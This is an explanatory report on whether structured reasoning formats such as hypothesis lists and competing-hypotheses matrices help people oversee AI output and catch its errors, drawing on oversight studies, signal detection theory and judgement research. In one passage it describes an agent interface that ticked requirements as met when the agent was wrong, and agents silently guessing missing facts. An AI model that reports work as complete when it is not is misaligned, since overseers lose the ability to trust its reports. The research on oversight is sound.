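# Do structured reasoning formats in AI outputs help people oversee AI and find its errors?

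## What are structured reasoning formats, and how can we tell whether they help?

A structured reasoning format is a required layout that separates the claims, evidence or steps in a piece of reasoning and marks how they relate. Such layouts are older than the AI systems that now fill them in. Intelligence services teach their analysts to use tables to compare the evidence with rival explanations, and teachers of critical thinking have students draw arguments as diagrams. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce such a table or diagram within seconds.

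These layouts attract interest because what people have to check has changed. Someone who hands a task to an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out a series of actions on its own, gets back finished work and must decide whether to accept, correct or reject it. This person, the overseer, can easily do the job badly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. Some described approving an agent's actions, or asking it for another fix, while looking only at whether the end result seemed to work. A layout that sets out the reasoning might make a proper check quicker and more reliable, or it might just look thorough.

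### One answer in four layouts

Suppose a restaurant manager finds the walk-in freezer warm on Monday morning. She gives an AI model the night's records from the temperature log, power meter, motor log and door sensor, and asks what went wrong. The model answers that the cooling circuit has probably lost refrigerant and that she should call a technician.

The answer is wrong. According to the door log, the door opened at 21:55 and stayed open until morning. The model misread the entry as the door closing.

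A chain of thought is reasoning written as a plain sequence of steps before the answer. Here it might run:

1. The temperature began to rise at 22:00.
2. The power meter shows no interruption, so the power did not fail.
3. The door closed at 21:55 and stayed closed, so warm air did not get in.
4. The motor ran all night without cooling the freezer.
5. A motor that runs without cooling points to a loss of refrigerant.

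A hypothesis set is an explicit list of the explanations under consideration:

- Loss of refrigerant: likely, because the motor ran without cooling.
- Power failure: unlikely, because the meter shows no interruption.
- Open door: unlikely, because the door closed at 21:55.

A dependency map shows which claims rest on which others. (An argument map is a dependency map of an argument, with objections as well as reasons linked to the claims they bear on.)

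- The freezer has lost refrigerant. This rests on:
  - the motor ran all night without cooling (motor log, temperature log)
  - the power did not fail (power meter)
  - the door stayed closed (door log, 21:55)

A competing-hypotheses matrix has hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and each cell rates how well the two fit:

| Evidence | Loss of refrigerant | Power failure | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
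| Temperature rose from 22:00 | fits | fits | fits |
| Power meter shows no interruption | fits | conflicts | fits |
| Motor ran all night | fits | conflicts | fits |
| Door closed at 21:55 | fits | fits | conflicts |

All four versions make the same false claim about the door, and none includes the log entry that would expose it, so the manager has to open the door log herself. The layouts differ in how clearly they show that this claim needs checking. In the chain of thought, it is one of five steps. In the dependency map, it is one of three supports, with its source beside it. In the matrix, it is the only row that separates a refrigerant leak from an open door. This makes it diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. The temperature row fits every hypothesis, so it doesn't help her choose. Once she corrects the door row, nothing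 in the matrix counts against the open door. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the intelligence procedure built on this kind of matrix, ranks hypotheses by how little evidence counts against them.

### Why structure might help, and why it might not

One argument for structured formats is that they make assumptions visible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm use Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one, and only three people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside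 Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Two people noticed this assumption, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The interface displayed the agent's steps at length, but people read past the agent's guess. A short line reading "assumed: price of a youth ticket" would have made the guess easier to notice. When the researchers later tried a summary with a list of assumptions, participants praised the list and two of them used it to find errors.

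A second argument is that some formats keep alternative explanations visible. Step 3 of the chain of thought in the freezer example rules out the open door in half a sentence. A hypothesis set or a matrix keeps the open door listed as a possible explanation, and a reader who sees three candidates may think of a fourth, such as a faulty thermometer.

The effort of checking also matters. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) draws on earlier work to argue that an explanation helps only if readers can use it to verify the answer, and that people verify only when the effort is low. A dependency map lets the manager check one supporting claim at a time. If the claim about the door fails, she can stop checking, because the conclusion depends on it.

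One argument against structured formats is that they can leave people with too much to read. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, showed ten people an early tool that turned a model's reasoning into a diagram of linked statements. Some found that the diagram had too many boxes and the boxes had too much text. One said that it "didn't really help me solve the problem", since they still had to read all the text. A matrix can also get large quickly, because it needs a cell for each pairing of a hypothesis with a piece of evidence. The freezer table has 12 cells, but a table with six hypotheses and fifteen pieces of evidence would have 90, each holding a judgement that could be wrong.

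Structure can also draw attention away from the error. Participants in the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the sums or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error somewhere else. The freezer manager could likewise spend her ten minutes on whether a running motor really implies a leak, when the problem is elsewhere.

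More troublingly, the layout itself may reassure people. Those who accepted a wrong answer in those experiments often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One version of the interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the agent was wrong. The researchers suspected that the ticks added to people's false confidence.

However, a show of diligence does not always make overseers gullible. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied "performed rigor", meaning statements that careful checking took place. Their overseers were five AI models, not people. Each model judged recommendations in 19 tasks, such as finding a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Half the recommendations broke one of the criteria, and the models were always shown a customer review that revealed the fault.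 The researchers varied only the account of the work that came with the recommendation, from none to a step-by-step walkthrough, and whether each review named its restaurant.

The models caught nearly every faulty recommendation regardless of the account. But when the reviews were unlabelled, the share of sound recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the detailed one. Labels reduced these false rejections, but the detailed account still increased them. Three models accounted for most of the increase, while the rates for two Claude models barely changed. No human judged these items, so it is unknown whether people would react the same way. Still, the result shows that a study that counts only missed errors can overlook a format's effect on false rejections.

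### Building a structure and reading one

Much of the older experience with structured formats comes from people who built the structure themselves. An analyst who fills in the freezer matrix by hand has to open the door log to write the door row, and has to decide what each record means for each explanation. A large part of any benefit may come from doing that work rather than from having the finished table. Similarly, students tend to learn more from drawing concept maps (diagrams that join ideas with labelled lines) than from studying finished ones.

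Reading a structured analysis is different from producing one, because the AI has already picked the hypotheses, selected the evidence and rated the cells. The overseer sees the results of those choices but little of what the AI passed over. One participant in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained that, with an agent's citations, "we can only validate by the path they go through". Another felt able to check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

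Someone overseeing an AI usually only reads its output. So even if analysts were found to reason better after building a matrix, that would not show whether a ready-made matrix helps someone catch a model's mistakes. The freezer manager could do some of the building herself, for instance by writing down the causes she can think of before she opens the model's answer, but that would take some of the time she hoped to save.

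### Measuring error detection

Researchers testing a format need answers whose correctness they already know, so they usually plant errors themselves. Lim and colleagues, for example, took pieces of reasoning that reached the right answer and added exactly one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, to some of them. They then showed participants a mix of altered and unaltered versions.

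The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker marks as wrong. The wrong outputs that the checker accepts are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker marks as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. The share of answers judged correctly also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each participant ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems, nine of them faulty, so anyone who rejected all ten unread would have judged 90% of them correctly.

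Localisation means naming the step in which the error occurs. It guards against counting it as a success when someone rejects a wrong solution without finding the error, and Zhou and colleagues asked for it whenever a participant rejected a solution. Localisation is also useful in practice. If a manager rejects the freezer diagnosis because she distrusts the power meter, but the error is in another step, she is right to reject the diagnosis but will have the meter tested needlessly.

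Over-reliance is following an AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. If the overseer can only accept or reject the AI's answer, these are the same as misses and false alarms. They become separate measures when the overseer has to produce an answer. Wang and colleagues had participants solve a puzzle, read an AI's reasoning about it, and answer again. On the trials where the AI was wrong, they counted how often people followed it, and separately how often people overrode it and reached the right answer. People can notice a problem and still not find the right answer. In the aquarium task, three people noticed the estimated youth price, but none of them arrived at the correct saving.

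An average over all trials can hide over-reliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) avoids this by reporting results separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Among 122 questions where the model had low confidence, one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

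Papers define "hit" and "false alarm" differently, sometimes in opposite ways. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a "hit" as accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" as accepting incorrect advice. A high false-alarm rate therefore indicates over-reliance in that paper, but needless rejection in this report.

Checking time is how long the overseer takes to reach a verdict. A shorter time is an improvement only if the error rates don't rise, since an overseer can also save time by accepting answers after only a glance.

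Preference and perceived clarity measure what an output was like to read, not how well people judged it. A clear layout makes the false claim about the freezer door as easy to follow as a true one. In the experiments on AI reasoning formats by Lim and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, the format that people liked best was not the one with which they judged best. Confidence is no better a guide. In a controlled experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 participants used a coding agent that delivered correct code, code with a hidden defect that still passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Many who missed them had actively checked the code, but only with generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

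### A hundred answers, ten of them wrong

Suppose an AI produces 100 answers and 10 of them are wrong. One group of overseers checks the answers in Format X, and a similar group checks them in Format Y.

| | Format X | Format Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 10 wrong answers) | 9 | 8 |
| Misses | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms (of 90 correct answers) | 18 | 9 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 10% |
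| Flags that are right | 9 of 27 | 8 of 17 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 81 | 89 |

Format X catches one more error than Format Y but produces twice as many false alarms, and two out of three of its flags are mistaken. Format Y yields more correct verdicts, 89 against 81, but that count is a poor measure because an overseer who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would score 90.

Which format is better depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Let *M* be the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The total harm is then *M* + 18*F* with Format X and 2*M* + 9*F* with Format Y, so X is better whenever a miss does more harm than nine false alarms. If each false alarm wastes ten minutes of rechecking, X is better when an accepted error does more harm than losing ninety minutes. A wrong drug dose easily does that much harm, but a wrong restaurant tip probably doesn't.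 Checking time also counts. If Format X takes a minute longer per answer, catching the one extra error also takes 100 more minutes of reading.

Which format is better depends just as much on the base rate *p*, the share of answers that are wrong. If the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, Format X is the better choice when *M*/*F* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. That threshold is 1 when half the answers are wrong and 99 when one in a hundred is wrong. With one in a hundred wrong, Format X would produce 9 hits and 198 false alarms per 1,000 answers. Fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct, and an overseer might understandably stop taking the flags seriously.

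There is a further question about these two formats, which is whether either one helps people tell good answers from bad. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates that ability from mere readiness to object, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a way to study human oversight of AI. The ability, or sensitivity, is

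*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

and the readiness to object, or criterion, is

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

where *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A lower *c* means that the overseer needs less evidence of a fault before rejecting.

*d′* is 2.12 for both formats (1.28 + 0.84 for Format X and 0.84 + 1.28 for Format Y), but the criterion is −0.22 for X and +0.22 for Y. On this model, Format X has made people more willing to report errors but no better at spotting them. A one-sentence instruction telling Format Y's readers to be stricter might have had the same effect. A format improves people's ability to detect errors only if it raises hits without a matching rise in false alarms, or lowers false alarms without losing hits.

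The AI overseers in Chen and colleagues' study show the same pattern in real data. When reviews were unlabelled, their accuracy was 80% with no account and 70% with the detailed account, even though their sensitivity rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.66. Accuracy fell because their criterion shifted from −0.94 to −1.59, making them readier to flag recommendations as faulty. The detailed account therefore cut the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but produced more false alarms. The researchers calculated that, with half of the recommendations faulty, this trade is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If one recommendation in ten were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 135 times as bad.

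With human overseers, the rates would probably change. In visual search studies, people miss far more targets when targets are rare. Researchers have found this effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment with people who label data for AI systems, also found that misses fell as targets became more common, while false alarms rose. In one part of the experiment, where a tenth of the items were targets, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets.

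*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the point to AI output. As models improve, their errors become rarer, so a highly accurate model may be harder to check than a mediocre one. Researchers testing reasoning formats tend to plant errors in a large share of the answers, because otherwise they would need very many participants to observe enough hits. A format with a 90% hit rate under those conditions could do much worse on a model that errs once in a hundred answers.

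## Does a list of possible explanations help people notice a missing one?

The hypothesis set, the simplest of the four layouts, keeps rival explanations in view, but only those the model listed, and the right one may be missing. Suppose the model in the freezer example had listed a loss of refrigerant, a faulty thermometer, an iced-up coil and "something else", but not the door. Every line might be accurate, so the manager would not find the problem by checking each one and would have to notice that the door was missing.

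Psychologists have studied how people deal with lists that leave out possible explanations since the 1970s. Their participants were mostly mechanics, doctors and students, and the experimenters wrote the lists.

### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees to study systems such as nuclear reactors and space capsules. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how much people's estimates depend on what the tree includes.

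In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999), who also devised ACH, describes one of their experiments. Experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same using the tree with three main branches removed.

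Leaving branches off the diagram doesn't change why cars fail to start, so the cases that the first group assigned to the three missing branches should have turned up under "all other problems" in the second group. That category grew by only half as much as it should have. If the first group had assigned 40 of the 100 cases to the missing branches (an invented figure), the second group would have added about 20 to "all other problems" and spread the other 20 over the branches they could see. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

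The experiment compared the two groups' estimates with each other rather than with actual breakdown rates, so it shows that the estimates are inconsistent but not which set is closer to the truth. Seeing "vandalism" on the full tree may have led people to overrate it. The task also didn't test whether anyone could identify the ignition as missing from the tree. Still, Heuer argued that experienced mechanics could and should have recognised the gap in such a simple, well-organised diagram, and that intelligence analysts would probably find gaps harder to recognise in their own material.

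In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject gave more accurate estimates than those who knew less, but even they did not fully account for the missing branches.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the effect. One is availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the label "all other problems" brings few to mind. Another is ambiguity. A corroded battery cable could count as a battery fault or a starting fault, so someone with an incomplete tree may file it under whichever branch remains. A third is credibility, since readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

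*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* reports an experiment designed to separate availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations. The researchers varied how credible the story behind the tree was, asked participants to come up with causes, and looked at how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a general problem, and ambiguity made it worse when a tree's designers could not remove the ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the effect, although participants had clear ideas of what a credible tree should look like.

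If that holds for AI output, a warning that "this list may be incomplete" probably won't help much, because the manager's problem is that she isn't thinking of the door, not that she trusts the list too much. However, a cover story in an experiment is a weak test of trust. Someone who has relied on the same model for months may well assume that its list includes everything important.

### Support theory

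Tversky and Koehler gave a more general account of why lists affect judgement in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky set out the theory in a few steps in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (1997).

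Each description *A* has some support, *s*(*A*), which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. When someone weighs *A* against an alternative *B*, and exactly one of them is true, the judged probability of *A* is its share of the total support:

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

So far this is ordinary weighing. The next step concerns detail. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same event, but the second description names its parts. The theory assumes that

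*s*(homicide) ≤ *s*(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ *s*(homicide by an acquaintance) + *s*(homicide by a stranger)

Naming the parts of a possibility usually adds to the support people see for it and never reduces that support, so people give the possibility a higher total probability. This is called the unpacking effect. Naming the parts of the alternative makes the original possibility seem less likely.

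"Something else" groups all the unlisted causes together without naming any of them. Its support is a fraction, *w*, of the total support those causes would have if they were named and the reader considered each in turn. Leaving them unnamed makes no difference when *w* is 1, but halves their support when *w* is 0.5.

Doctors show the effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

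"None of the above" received 50% on average with the short list. With the long list, it and the three added diagnoses together received 69%. The odds of a diagnosis outside the short list against one on it therefore rose from 1:1 to about 2.2:1, which makes *w* roughly 0.45 in the formula. The fit is only rough, because the basic form of the theory implies that both diagnoses on the short list should shrink in proportion. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, while ectopic pregnancy, by subtraction, fell only from about 19% to 15%.

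The longer list may have reminded some doctors of appendicitis, but forgetting can't explain everything. The same researchers described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving hospital, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% instead of 100%. The physicians already knew that the other outcomes were possible. They seem to have given more attention to the outcome they were asked about than to the others.

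Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people overrate whatever they are asked about. They gave the case to 149 medical students and asked half of them for the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay and the other half for the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%, which suggests that the students weren't overrating whichever outcome they were asked about. With only two possible outcomes, neither was a category that combined several unlisted possibilities. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% for two-way splits, and proposed a revised theory to account for them.

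The unpacking effect itself has held up better. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found the effect in intelligence analysts. It also describes an earlier experiment by Mandel in which students forecast terrorist attacks. Separate estimates for attacks by Al Qaeda and by anyone else added up to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole.

### How a model's list can shift a judgement

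A model decides which possibilities to name and how finely to divide them. Suppose the manager sees the evidence for each cause of the warm freezer as follows: 3 for a refrigerant leak, 2 for an open door, 1 for a faulty thermometer and 1 for an iced-up coil. Suppose also that a cause loses half its support when nobody names it. The formula then gives these results:

| Explanations the model lists | Judged probability of a leak |
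|---|---|
| Leak; something else | 3 / (3 + 2) = 60% |
| Leak; thermometer; coil; something else | 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 50% |
| Leak; thermometer; coil; open door | 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 43% |
| Leak at a valve; leak at a joint; leak in a pipe; something else | 5 / (5 + 2) = 71% |

In the last row, the three kinds of leak have supports of 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 5, compared with 3 when "leak" was a single item. The evidence is the same in every row, and none of the lists contains a false statement, yet the manager's confidence in a leak ranges from 43% to 71%. She might call the technician straight away at 71% but look at the door first at 43%.

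The second row is the list from the start of this section. It leaves out the true cause, the open door, which would get 29% if the model named it. "Something else" gets only 17%. On these numbers, the incomplete list is still better than the bare diagnosis in the first row, because it lowers her confidence in the leak. The fault-tree experiment compared an incomplete list with a fuller one, not with no list, so it gives no reason to prefer a model that offers only the explanation it rates most likely.

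Persuasive writing can add to the distortion. Koehler and colleagues proposed that people discount the unnamed alternatives more heavily when the leading explanation looks strong:

*w* = 1 − *b* × *s*(*A*)

where *b* is a positive constant. The idea is that someone with a good case in front of them has less reason to work out what "something else" might include.

In their first experiment, 115 Stanford students and staff estimated the chance that a college student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They knew that the student's major was one of the four, and they knew one course the student had taken. They judged each major separately. For all but seven participants, the four probabilities added up to more than 100%. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which suit all four majors, than when it was French literature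 or modern physics, which suit none of them especially well.

Evidence that fits every explanation can therefore still raise confidence in whichever one the reader is considering, and an AI answer can easily contain a dozen pieces of such evidence. Suppose the model adds that the freezer is twelve years old. Age makes a leak more plausible, but also a worn door latch, a failing thermometer and an iced-up coil. If it raises the support for each of the four causes by a quarter, the manager has learned nothing about which one is responsible. Yet with *b* set at 1/6, which gives the *w* of 0.5 used above, her confidence in a leak rises from 60% to 67% when the only alternative listed is "something else".

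### Asking for another explanation

Redelmeier and colleagues suggested that doctors break up broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against everything else. They did not test this advice, but another of their experiments suggests it would change people's decisions. They gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. For half the students, the description ended with a note that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the other half, the note also listed four others, including an infection inside the skull. In the first group, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% in the second.

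The case had no known right answer, so it is unclear whether the extra scans would have been a good thing. The students may also have taken the mention of a brain infection as a hint that somebody suspected one. The researchers accepted that such hints could contribute to their results but argued that hints could not explain all of them. For an overseer, a long list of alternatives could make correct answers look doubtful too, which would raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, like Format X in the earlier example.

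Another approach is to ask readers to look for alternatives themselves. A consider-the-opposite prompt is an instruction to suppose that one's conclusion is wrong, or that the evidence had come out the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston tried this in 1984 with people who held firm views on the death penalty and were reading research about its effects. Participants assessed the research more even-handedly when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference.

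That is a remedy for biased reading of evidence, which is a different problem from a missing explanation. The opposite of "the freezer has a leak" is "the freezer does not have a leak", which only says that the cause is something else. If support theory is right, the manager still needs to name a particular cause.

Asking people to name many causes can backfire, though. In the second experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, participants listed either fewer or more reasons for a failure before dividing up the probabilities. Those who listed more gave less weight to "all other problems". They had found the task harder, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems must be rare. In two further experiments, people who knew little about the subject went by how easily reasons came to mind, while people who knew more went by the reasons themselves. Asking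 a novice for one or two other causes therefore looks safer than asking for ten, while an expert can probably handle the longer request.

Timing may matter too. If the manager lists her own causes before seeing the model's list, the list can't narrow her thinking. But people tend to hold on to their own explanations longer than ones they were given, even against the evidence. If she had blamed a faulty thermometer, she might keep blaming it after the model gave the correct cause.

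Heuer recommended that analysts ask a more specific question when they are about to write that there is "no evidence" for something, which is whether they could realistically expect to see such evidence if it were true. His example was India's nuclear tests in 1998, before which American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer thought that analysts using ACH would certainly have listed the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations. That is easier to say in hindsight, and making a list doesn't ensure that anyone will think of the right hypothesis. The question is still useful because it prompts people to check what was searched. If the freezer model reports no sign of an open door, the manager should ask whether it looked at the door log.

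### Lists written by AI models

An overseer needs such questions less if the model's list is complete. Researchers can measure completeness with artificial problems in which they know every explanation that fits the data. They can check whether each of the model's hypotheses fits, whether the hypotheses differ from one another, and how many of the possible explanations the model found. A model could do perfectly on the first two measures and still miss most of the possibilities. In tests on artificial data in 2025, language models found some but not all of the patterns that the researchers had built in, and did worse as the problems got harder. Newer models may well do better, but with a real freezer no one knows every possible explanation, so the manager can't tell how complete her list is.

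No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people notice when the correct explanation has been removed from an AI's list. The experiment would not be difficult to run. Some participants would get complete lists and others lists without the correct explanation, and everyone would say whether something important was missing and, if so, what. A third group would get only the model's preferred explanation, to show whether an incomplete list leaves people better or worse off than no list.

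## How does a competing-hypotheses matrix work, and when does it mislead?

A competing-hypotheses matrix compares every possible explanation with every piece of evidence. Richards Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the procedure built on this matrix, at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the 1970s. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, writes that Heuer's work is still widely influential and that it drew on cognitive psychology research about how people make judgements from incomplete information.

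In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, Heuer writes that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the available information supports it, and stop looking if it does. Decision researchers call this satisficing, which means taking the first satisfactory solution instead of comparing all the candidates. But most of the evidence for a favourite explanation may fit its rivals just as well. A high temperature, for example, shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer thought that few people could keep several hypotheses in mind and test every item of evidence against each, so he had analysts do it on paper.

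### The eight steps

1. List the hypotheses. People with different backgrounds should suggest every possibility before anyone judges how likely each one is. Heuer warned against dropping a hypothesis merely because nothing supports it yet, and thought that more than seven might be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. These include the analyst's own assumptions, and things that should have turned up if a hypothesis were true but haven't.
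3. Fill in the matrix one row at a time, asking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis in turn.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and move any evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart to a separate list.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by working down the columns. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Test how sensitive the conclusion is to a few decisive items. Ask what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
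7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future indicators, meaning things that would show that events are taking a different course.

Heuer illustrates the method with the question of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993, using evidence he made up. Saddam Hussein might say one thing and do another, so his public statement about retaliation fits every hypothesis and has no diagnostic value. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents have some diagnostic value because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate. The item that counts most heavily against one of the hypotheses is an assumption rather than a report, which is why analysts list assumptions as well as facts in step 2.

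In the freezer example, step 4 removes the temperature row, and step 5 counts no conflicts for a refrigerant leak, one for an open door and two for a power failure. Step 6 is the manager's best chance of catching the model's mistake, because she checks the door log, the decisive evidence, before calling a technician. Heuer saw this as an advantage of ACH, since analysts are often told to question their assumptions but seldom know which ones. Step 6 works here because the open door is on the list of hypotheses and the model's error happens to be in the decisive row.

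### Why the hypothesis with more support can lose

Some versions of ACH use numbers in the cells. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami describe a scale from 2 (highly consistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The analyst rates every cell but adds up only the negative numbers.

In their example, Hypothesis A is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five pieces of evidence, and Hypothesis B is rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The inconsistency score counts only the negative ratings, so A scores −2 and B scores −1. B therefore ranks first, even though four of the five items fit A very well and only one fits B at all.

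*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes a form of ACH in which analysts also rate each item's credibility and relevance. Using those ratings as weights would still leave B ahead of A. Both negative numbers are in the last row, so a weight of *w* on that row gives A a score of −2*w* and B a score of −*w*.

### The same table with Bayes' theorem

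Bayes' theorem is the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It requires a likelihood for each cell, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Heuer suggested entering such probabilities as an optional refinement. With two hypotheses, the theorem multiplies the odds before the evidence by one ratio for each item:

*P*(A | evidence) / *P*(B | evidence) = [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] × [*P*(*e*₁ | A) / *P*(*e*₁ | B)] × … × [*P*(*e*₅ | A) / *P*(*e*₅ | B)]

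Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items are independent under each hypothesis. This means that if we knew which hypothesis was true, learning about one item would not change how likely we thought the others were.

To apply the theorem to the example, suppose that ratings of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 stand for likelihoods of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that A and B are the only possibilities and have equal base rates.

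| Evidence | Rating for A | Rating for B | Likelihood if A | Likelihood if B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| ACH score, or product | −2 | −1 | 0.0656 | 0.0263 | 2.50 |

Item 5 divides A's odds by 3, but the other four items together multiply them by 7.5. The resulting odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of about 71%.

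The likelihoods are an assumption, though. The ACH instructions don't say that "highly inconsistent" means one chance in ten, and other choices give other answers:

| Likelihoods for ratings of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.99, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.01 | 29% |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.01 | 20% |

If the first four likelihoods stay at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the verdict changes to B when the likelihood for −2 drops below 4%. ACH is therefore right to prefer B if the analyst reserves −2 for evidence that would be nearly impossible under the hypothesis, but probably wrong if the analyst uses −2 for any evidence that seems somewhat hard to reconcile with it.

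The third row of the table also shows why Heuer's emphasis on contrary evidence is partly justified. If a neutral rating means a likelihood of 0.5, an item that fits hypothesis A perfectly can at most double A's odds against a hypothesis rated neutral on that item, but an item can reduce those odds without limit. One observation that is very unlikely under A can therefore outweigh many that mildly support it. Whether it does depends on the likelihoods, which the ACH score doesn't include.

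### Objections to the scoring

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule of ignoring supporting evidence comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Intelligence questions are usually about particular events, such as whether a certain country is building a bomb, and a single report rarely settles those.

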